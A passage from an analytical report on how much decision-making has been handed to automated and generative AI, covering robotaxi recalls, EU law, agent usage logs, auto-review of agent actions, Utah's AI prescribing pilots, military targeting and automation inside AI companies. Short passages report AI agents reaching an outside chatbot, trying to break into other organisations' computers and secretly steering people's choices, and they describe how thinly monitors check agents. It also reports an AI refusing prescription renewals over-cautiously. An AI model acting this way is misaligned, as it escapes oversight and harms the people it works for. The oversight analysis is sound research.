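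The first pause had followed similar incidents in the spring. In June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July, but the November recall documents list 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. A separate recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Both recalls apparently covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo had fixed one fault before filing the recall but was still working on the other.

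The good crash record and the ban are compatible. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets and excludes freeways, so it can't show how safely the cars handle a closed freeway lane. An average over millions of miles can also hide a rare but dangerous fault, which all cars running the same software will share. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make the record harder to interpret, because older versions drove many of the miles.

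Waymo's expansion roughly followed the stakes-first principle. The company opened its service to the public on city streets in Phoenix in 2020 and offered freeway trips in California only in November 2025, after years of testing. The state responded to near misses with a new limit but left the city service running. It acted after the software had failed but before anyone was hurt, much earlier in the sequence than in the trading cases. The cars' behaviour was also easy to see, because a robotaxi among road workers attracts more attention than an unread email.

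### European limits on automated decisions

France restricted automated judgements of people in January 1978, before most of the systems in the table existed. Its data protection law barred courts from using an automated profile to judge someone's behaviour, and barred public bodies and companies from using one as the only basis for a decision. The law followed a public outcry in 1974 over a government plan to link citizens' files through a single identity number, rather than over harm that automated decisions had already done.

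The European Union extended the idea in a 1995 directive, which gave people the right not to be subject to a decision with serious effects if it was based only on a computer's evaluation of them, for example of their creditworthiness or performance at work. The General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018, kept this right and strengthened the conditions for exceptions. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

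These exceptions cover a lot of ordinary automation. Dutch computers kept awarding student grants and issuing speeding fines under the directive, and Germany authorised fully automatic tax assessments in the year after the regulation passed. The limits also did little to restrict systems that left a person formally in charge, such as the one in the Dutch childcare scandal.

Courts have begun to examine whether humans are really involved in decisions or only formally so. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts with little more than symbolic human participation. That December the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In the 28 years between the directive and that ruling, a lender could argue that its own staff had made the decision.

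The European rules probably changed procedures more than which decisions machines made. They gave people grounds to demand an explanation or a review, and companies a reason to add a human step. It is hard to show that they stopped any particular decision from being automated. French judges do not sentence people by computer, but the rules may not be the reason, since American judges kept the final say on bail without a similar national law.

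### Precautions that leave no record

Counting well-known failures makes safeguards seem to come later and work less well than they do. Suppose 80 of 100 automated systems have adequate safeguards from the start. If five of those 80 fail and ten of the other 20 fail, two-thirds of the failures will involve systems without adequate safeguards, although four-fifths of all the systems had them. A history based on inquiries would mostly describe the 15 failures.

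A bank that tests a payment limit, finds a fault and repairs it before launch usually tells nobody, so the public rarely learns about safeguards that came before failures. The futures exchange's five-second pause is an exception, but it is widely known only because the stock market failed at the same time. Automatic landing is another exception, because its engineers published their safety analysis.

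The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because a rule that seems to have come first may be a response to small accidents that never became public, and a system without a recorded failure may have had many. Recall filings reduce both problems a little because they can include minor incidents. Waymo's, for example, listed 11 in which nobody was hurt. But like the Patriot inquiries, these filings leave out the cases the machine handled correctly.

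## Usage data and surveys: what generative AI is allowed to do

Inquiries and recalls follow failures, but AI companies also keep logs of ordinary use, which include actions that nobody complained about. The most useful logs for this question come from AI agents, because they can edit files, send emails or place orders as well as write text.

### A million tool calls

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a program or use an outside service. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that the company's customers had built on its Claude models. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk (the harm a mistake could do) and for autonomy (how independently the agent was working). The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group.

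Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic reports that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, but it counts any kind of involvement, not just approval of each action. Even by that definition, the figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

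| Type of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Apart from the last row, which probably comes from security tests, agents had less autonomy where the risk was higher, as the stakes-first principle predicts. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic listed these groups for scoring high on risk or on autonomy, and leaving out groups that are low on both can create this pattern even if risk and autonomy are unrelated. Across all the groups, risk was mostly low and autonomy varied widely. Few groups were high on both, but that is also weak evidence. If 5% of groups were high-risk and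 20% were highly autonomous, only 1% would be both if the two were unrelated.

The data cover one company's customers and show each call in isolation. Anthropic can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real, or whether a person checked an agent's work afterwards. Because the logs leave out work that people kept for themselves, they can be used to measure what share of agents' actions involve software, but not what share of software decisions agents make.

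### Irreversible actions

At a rate of 0.8%, a million tool calls include 8,000 irreversible actions. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which is usually harmless. If one in 1,000 irreversible actions did serious harm (a hypothetical rate), there would be eight such cases per million calls, or 800 a day for a service that handled 100 million calls a day. The total stakes would then be high even though each decision's stakes were low.

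The percentage also depends on whether one counts calls or jobs. If an agent edits a program 99 times and then emails it to a customer, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but the job as a whole is irreversible. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents jobs with many calls, such as software work with repeated file edits. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action is therefore probably well above 0.8%. If such actions were spread at random, a job with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

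### Why people were less involved in complex work

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. This is evidence against the idea that people hand over simple work first and supervise difficult work more closely.

Anthropic offers two explanations. The first is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If each approval took ten seconds, a task with 600 actions would need an hour and 40 minutes of someone's attention. The second is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Anthropic couldn't test this on its customers' agents, because it couldn't measure how experienced their users were.

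The first explanation is the volume explanation applied to a single job. Neither explanation implies that people ignore stakes, because a task's complexity doesn't determine its stakes. A one-line change that takes down a bank's website does more harm than a bug in a complicated program that nobody uses.

Agents have since taken on longer jobs. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, had given it at least one task that a model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

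### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic could follow whole sessions of its programming agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Many users had therefore moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

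Growing trust could explain this, but so could the product's design, because Claude Code asked for approval until users changed the default setting. People who disliked giving it more freedom may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

During 2026, AI companies also automated much of the approval of AI actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of Claude's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

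To test how carefully people read Claude Code's permission requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the tool and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic reviewer blocked 89%. Testers who had already answered at least 50 requests rejected about 5%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic benefits commercially from a product that interrupts less. Neither point seems likely to explain the whole gap between the testers and the automatic reviewer.

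In August, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps.

OpenAI had introduced a similar reviewer for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven, and the agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases. The agent therefore stopped to ask a person three times instead of 720.

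Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its reviewer to be more lenient when the stakes are lower. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

These tools review individual actions according to what is at stake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer checks commands that could delete shared work or send data elsewhere, but not edits to a project's own files, because version control lets programmers inspect those edits and keeps earlier versions.

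But whether to run a dangerous command is itself a high-stakes decision. Companies automated it because people had to make it too often and, at least in Anthropic's test, made it badly. High stakes therefore favoured automation, as with the hospital scans in the cost-benefit model.

The reviewer still makes serious mistakes. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automatic review for all his own coding but switches back to manual approval when the work affects other teams.

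### Serious questions and routine documents

People also bring serious matters to chatbots, but mostly for advice or help with a draft. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. About a third contained no task that the researchers could assess. Of the rest, 56% were consequential or high-stakes, meaning mistakes could affect other people, be hard to undo or cost a lot. Legal and financial questions had the highest stakes.

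The person led the work in 72% of conversations. The AI worked mostly on its own in 18%, and this was most common when people wanted slides, a document in another format, or a spreadsheet. Users took the AI's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks, compared with 13% of those about high-stakes tasks.

This is some of the better evidence for the low-stakes explanation, because it comes from a single product over the same two weeks. But slides and converted documents are also easy to specify and quick to check, so low stakes may not be the main reason people let the AI lead. The ratings are also uncertain, because Claude assigned them using instructions that researchers had refined until it agreed with people on just ten sample conversations for each question. The sample also excludes business customers, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research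 on how people use Claude"* (2026).

### What people who build agents report

Surveys can cover motives and checks that the logs don't record. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people working on 86 agents in regular or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Of the agents whose builders answered the question, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The teams said they limited steps because the problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable, and long runs were too slow.

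The main reasons for building agents were higher productivity (80%) and fewer hours of human work (72%). Only 12% named reducing risk. Two-thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond, which counts against the idea that people automated these decisions because they had no time to make them.

Teams did consider stakes when they chose where to start. Several released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were nearby to catch them. Others let agents read live systems but not change them.

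The survey shows early use spread more evenly across fields than Anthropic's data, which software dominates. Technology accounted for 48% of the agents in the survey, finance and banking for 44%, and corporate services for 42%, with some agents in more than one category. Software's share is larger in Anthropic's data partly because a coding agent makes many tool calls per job, while the survey counts each agent once. But the survey's respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events about agents, so its percentages may not be typical either.

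Interviews suggest that the need to check AI's work limits its autonomy, even in software. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people at 12 companies. Seven companies used AI only as an assistant in regular work, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one used several agents together. Most uses were close to code, where tests and logs could catch some errors. A person still had to judge whether the result was what the company wanted, and one company in a safety-regulated field required two people to review code.

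Human review can be less thorough than it sounds. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. When code was hard to review, some developers treated passed tests as a guarantee that it was correct. A log might record a human in the loop in such cases, even though the developer relied on automated tests.

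### Customer service

Customer service was one of the first large uses of generative AI outside programming. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said that this equalled the work of 700 full-time staff, that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%.

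The staffing figure is hard to interpret. It implies that each of the 700 people would have handled about 150 chats per working day. At 11 minutes each, that would take more than 27 hours, so Klarna must have assumed that staff handle several chats at once or left out many of the easiest ones. A fall in repeat enquiries is also ambiguous, because customers may stop writing when they give up as well as when their problem is solved.

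In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and quality had suffered. Klarna kept its AI assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. That August, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had introduced a voice bot, reversed a decision to cut 45 call-centre jobs. Both companies changed their staffing plans because of poor service or a misjudged workload, rather than because of a single disastrous answer from the AI.

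Most customer enquiries are low-stakes, but they are also numerous, repetitive and expensive to staff, so low stakes are only one possible reason they were automated early. Customer service's small share of Anthropic's tool calls probably understates its importance, because an agent can answer a customer with a few calls, while a programming job may need hundreds.

### Why coding came first

Low stakes alone don't explain why agents took over so much coding. In interviews at Anthropic, engineers said they delegated low-stakes work such as throwaway code, but also work that was easy to verify or boring. Software can also be dangerous, as Knight Capital's failure showed. A draft of a program is fairly harmless mainly because programmers can test it and restore the previous version, and they had ways to do both long before AI agents existed.

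The explanation based on testing has the most direct support. Anthropic suggests that coding agents are easier to trust because people can run the code and see whether it works. Pan and colleagues describe coding as a rare case where fast, automatic checks are available, while an agent that handles insurance approvals may get feedback only when a payment fails or a patient's treatment is delayed. Such checks also help developers train AI, which is the verifiability argument.

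Labour cost helps explain why companies wanted agents, but not why they started with programmers, since lawyers and doctors are expensive too. Familiarity is a better explanation, because the people who built the agents were programmers themselves. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that nearly all OpenAI employees used Codex. Among ChatGPT and Codex users outside the company, 17.3% of those with business accounts and under 1% of those with personal accounts used Codex.

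Legal work has few automatic tests, yet the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. This suggests that familiarity, encouragement and unlimited access can lead to early use without such tests. But output measures how much text the AI produced, not how many decisions it made, and all the researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors.

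Coding agents have also started doing other work. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions in which a person took part. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent installing, running and monitoring software rose from 14% to 21%, although mistakes in a live system can be harder to undo than mistakes in a draft. Writing documents and analysing data grew faster, from about 10% to 20%. Over the whole period, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it.

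## Case records of consequential decisions given to generative AI

Usage logs mostly record common actions such as editing code, so they contain little information about rare but serious decisions, like whether to renew a heart patient's medicine or which building to bomb. By 2026 organisations were using AI in several decisions of this kind, and the people involved had very different powers to overrule it.

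| Decision | Who approves it | Who can stop it | Remedy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a prescription, Utah | A doctor at first, later the AI | The patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor, and the state can end the pilot | Complaint or malpractice claim |
| Prescribing an acne treatment, Utah | Doctors for the first 100 patients, then the AI | The patient can ask for a doctor, and the state can end the pilot | Complaint or malpractice claim |
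| Cancelling a government contract | Officials, using an AI's list | Senior officials | Claim against the agency |
| Settling a construction dispute | A human arbitrator, using an AI's draft | The same arbitrator | Court, on narrow grounds |
| Paying for a Medicare treatment | Software can approve, but only a clinician can refuse | The clinician | New request or appeal |
| Attacking a military target | An officer, using an AI's suggestions | Commanders | Usually none for the people hit |
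| Developing a new AI model | AI for much of the work, senior staff for the main decisions | Company staff | No clear route for outsiders |

In the contract, arbitration and military cases the AI officially only advises.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office openly follows the stakes-first principle. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it asks for more evidence as the risk rises. It has kept controlled drugs, emergency care and unstable patients out of its pilots.

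Doctronic was the first company to get permission for a medical use. Its chatbot began renewing prescriptions in January 2026 for $4 each. The service covers 191 drugs, including ones for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. The chatbot confirms that the patient has a valid prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

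The agreement reduces supervision in steps. Doctors approve the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before they reach a pharmacy, and review the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). After that, they check only a sample. Each group needs the state's approval to move past the first step.

Originally, 250 renewals across all the drugs would have been enough, which is little more than one per drug. Even 250 in one group is a small sample for detecting rare errors. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, the first 250 would have only a 22% chance of including one. The state also removed two drugs from the list after signing the agreement: butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Regulators who apply the principle can misjudge the stakes at first, so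 it helps if they can change the list.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's AI prescription-renewal pilot. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The board has only an advisory role. Its chair, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues had learned about the programme from the news (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

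### What Doctronic's results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If a doctor wanted more information first, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

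The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second doctor could only raise it. No second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had accepted, so a mistake that both the AI and the first doctor missed counts as agreement. In the other 28% of cases the AI declined to renew, and doctors thought 31% of those decisions were too cautious. The company says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals.

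Doctronic later reported more figures to the state, which the public radio station KUER published in October. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Two doctors disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 cases. That is at least 2% of completed renewals if all 13 were among them, but 0.6% of all requests if the cases could have come from any request. As Nonalgorithmic points out, the state is only now checking the company's figures, using ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

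Agreement between doctors and the AI is also a limited test when neither has all the relevant facts. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. Researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine found no evidence in the public documents that the system has access to the results, and warned that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see".

It is also unclear how easily an injured patient could get compensation. The state says that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription and that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The JAMA researchers report that Doctronic's terms deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. If those terms are enforceable, the patient bears part of the loss from an error, and the company has less reason to prevent errors.

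### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to issue new prescriptions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports a starting price of $4.99 a month. The AI chooses from a fixed list of creams and gels, based on photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions. It may not treat children, pregnant women or anyone with severe acne, and it may not prescribe pills.

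ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. In the third, doctors review a sample each week. The state's own description is stricter about the first stage, which needs two doctors per prescription, but looser about the later ones, with weekly reviews and then monthly checks of at least 10%. To advance, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations.

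Utah's pilots are a rare case in which officials wrote down the stakes-first principle and then built a programme on it. But harm alone doesn't explain the order of the pilots. Heart drugs came before acne cream, even though a wrongly renewed heart drug can put someone in hospital, while the wrong acne cream usually irritates the skin. The state says it started with renewals because the task is narrow and its safety question is easy to state, which is closer to the written-rules explanation. Officials also treat starting a treatment as a bigger responsibility than continuing one that a doctor chose. They can only approve what companies propose, so the order partly depends on who applied.

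Federal regulators could still intervene, because Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device that needs federal review. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for federal review.

### Contracts, arbitration and insurance

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, used a language model to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and found that it gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable" and valued over 1,000 at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

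Officials reviewed the list of contracts the AI had marked before cancelling any, so the AI's role was advisory. ProPublica identified about two dozen contracts on the list that the department had cancelled, but it is hard to tell whether the AI's label was the reason. Such a list can still influence which contracts are cancelled if officials examine only the marked ones, much as the Dutch tax authority's model influenced outcomes by selecting which families to investigate.

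The American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 for construction disputes argued only in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it, changes it if necessary and signs it. American courts overturn arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, so a mistake the arbitrator misses may be permanent. The association started with cases that have no witnesses to assess and a large stock of earlier decisions to learn from, which makes them easier to automate but does not reduce the sums in dispute.

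In January 2026 Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which technology companies help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. The companies may use any kind of AI, not only generative AI. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment, but approvals don't require one. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to want refusals.

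The Medicare rule fits the stakes, because a mistaken approval costs the government money while a mistaken refusal can deny a patient treatment. Doctronic's system also automates approvals and leaves everything else to a person, but there a mistaken approval can injure the patient. The risk of harm therefore doesn't explain why both systems automate approvals. A simpler explanation is that approvals are the most common result, so automating them saves the most work, and few people complain about getting what they asked for.

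### Choosing military targets

Maven, an American military system, began in 2017 with software to find objects in drone footage. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, cites press reports that the armed forces used Anthropic's Claude inside Maven during the 2026 war with Iran. The system proposed targets, and people decided whether to attack them. Analysts quoted in those reports thought people alone could not have kept up the pace of the strikes.

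ARI doubts that analysts had the time and ability to assess what the system proposed. It points to targeting errors in the same campaign, but doesn't show that the AI caused them or that people working without it would have made fewer. Because the military records are secret, the case is weak evidence about accuracy, but it is better evidence that the military used AI to advise on a very dangerous decision because of the volume involved.

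An AI system that only gives advice can come close to making the decision when people have too little time to check its proposals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system proposes 1,000 targets a day. Checking each one for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If only two people are available, each target gets less than a minute.

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds isn't enough to find out that the information on screen is wrong, though it might be enough to notice that a target is labelled on screen as a hospital.

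AI developers may have little control over such uses. Anthropic wanted to keep certain safety limits in its Pentagon contract, but the Pentagon refused, and Anthropic sued the government in March 2026.

### Who does the work in AI companies

AI companies have given their own models more authority than any of the customers above have. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, collected the companies' published figures in November 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between doing the research, reviewing it, and making the main decisions about it.

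Carrying out the work is the most automated step. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. An engineer may have asked for each change and accepted the result, so Claude didn't necessarily make 90% of the decisions. OpenAI's research staff used 5.7 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work.

Anthropic also grades its research and engineering work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Two of the levels matter most here:

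- AI "collaborates" when it does large pieces of a task under close direction, while people make the choices and put the pieces together.
- AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct it and approve the result.

The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at the "collaborates" level or above, so people still closely directed about two-thirds of the work. Anthropic says Claude was not fully autonomous in any category it measured. "Leads" therefore describes how much people delegate within a task, and a person still approves the output.

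The rise was very fast, but Anthropic does the grading itself and gives only company-wide averages. An average of 26% could mean that Claude leads a quarter of the steps in every project, or that it leads every step in a quarter of the projects. Pistillo and colleagues worry more about the second possibility, because a whole line of research could then run with little human direction. They want companies to publish the figures by type of task.

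### Who reviews it

Other AI systems do most of the safety monitoring. At Anthropic, they flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week as possibly harmful. More AI systems then filter and summarise the flagged records, and people read about 50. Since the monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, the agents must produce 50–100 million records a week, of which people read at most one in a million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and exclude the code checks engineers do as part of their ordinary work.

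There are too many records for people to read them all. At a minute each, 50 million records would keep about 21,000 people busy full-time. But people could read many more of the flagged records than they do. At ten minutes each, 100,000 records would need a little over 400 people, which a company of Anthropic's size could afford, while reading 50 takes one person about a day. Anthropic must therefore either trust its filters or think that more reading isn't worth the cost.

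Outsiders can't easily assess whether that trust is justified. If 20 of the 100,000 flagged records showed a real danger and people read 50 at random, they would find one about every two years. So human review is useful only if the filters pick out the right 50, and Anthropic says it has not tested its summaries or its human reviewers extensively. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known faults and counting how many get through, as American airport security does when it projects fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray images.

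A machine can sometimes check work better than people can. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. One person would need thousands of years to read everything the agents wrote, but a computer checked the final proof step by step, so nobody has to. No comparable test exists for whether an agent is secretly doing something its owners don't want.

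People can be slow to act even when monitoring works. After one OpenAI agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. In 2026, agents inside several leading companies also tried to break into other organisations' computers.

### Who makes the main decisions

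People still decide which general directions to pursue and whether to take consequential steps, such as an expensive training run or the release of a model. The body of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* calls decision-making the least automated part, and the definition of "leads" includes human approval. The report's summary infers from the 26% figure that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions, but the body doesn't support this.

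There are early signs of change. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. Anthropic is considering a rule that would reserve certain decisions for people but has not said which ones. Human approval may also be a weaker check than it looks. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that an AI agent was secretly promoting, although this figure alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen it anyway.

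The companies have a strong reason to hand more over to AI. Anthropic reports that Claude spends around 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person. Removing the waits would make the sessions five times faster if nothing else slowed them down. This is the bottleneck effect from the cost-benefit model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect AI to run the whole research process by 2027 or 2028.

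AI companies have so far automated doing the work first, then reviewing it, then making decisions. This order seems to fit the principle that low-stakes tasks are automated first, except that companies also automated monitoring for dangerous behaviour early, a high-stakes job, because there was so much to monitor. These companies have no equivalent of Utah's regulator, which can refuse to let a company move to the next stage, and outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI, assessed Anthropic's research, readers could not see most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

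Pistillo and colleagues argue that a federal centre should set a reporting standard, with independent checks of the kind Apollo already carries out. Most of their figures come from the companies, which gain from seeming advanced and so have little reason to understate their automation.

### Why usage logs look safer

Anthropic's study of its customers' agents found that most actions were low-risk and only 0.8% looked irreversible. This is compatible with AI making some dangerous decisions, partly because such decisions are few. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months. If each renewal took 20 tool calls, a figure assumed here for illustration, the total would be fewer than 12,000 calls, while Anthropic's sample alone contained nearly a million.

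The study also leaves out Anthropic's own research. Case records have the opposite bias. Journalists and campaigners look for decisions that could do serious harm, so the records don't show how common such decisions are.

The study rated each action separately. When an engineer asks Claude to change a few lines in a program that filters text, the action looks harmless and is easy to undo. But if the program selects the next model's training material, an unnoticed mistake could affect every answer that model gives.
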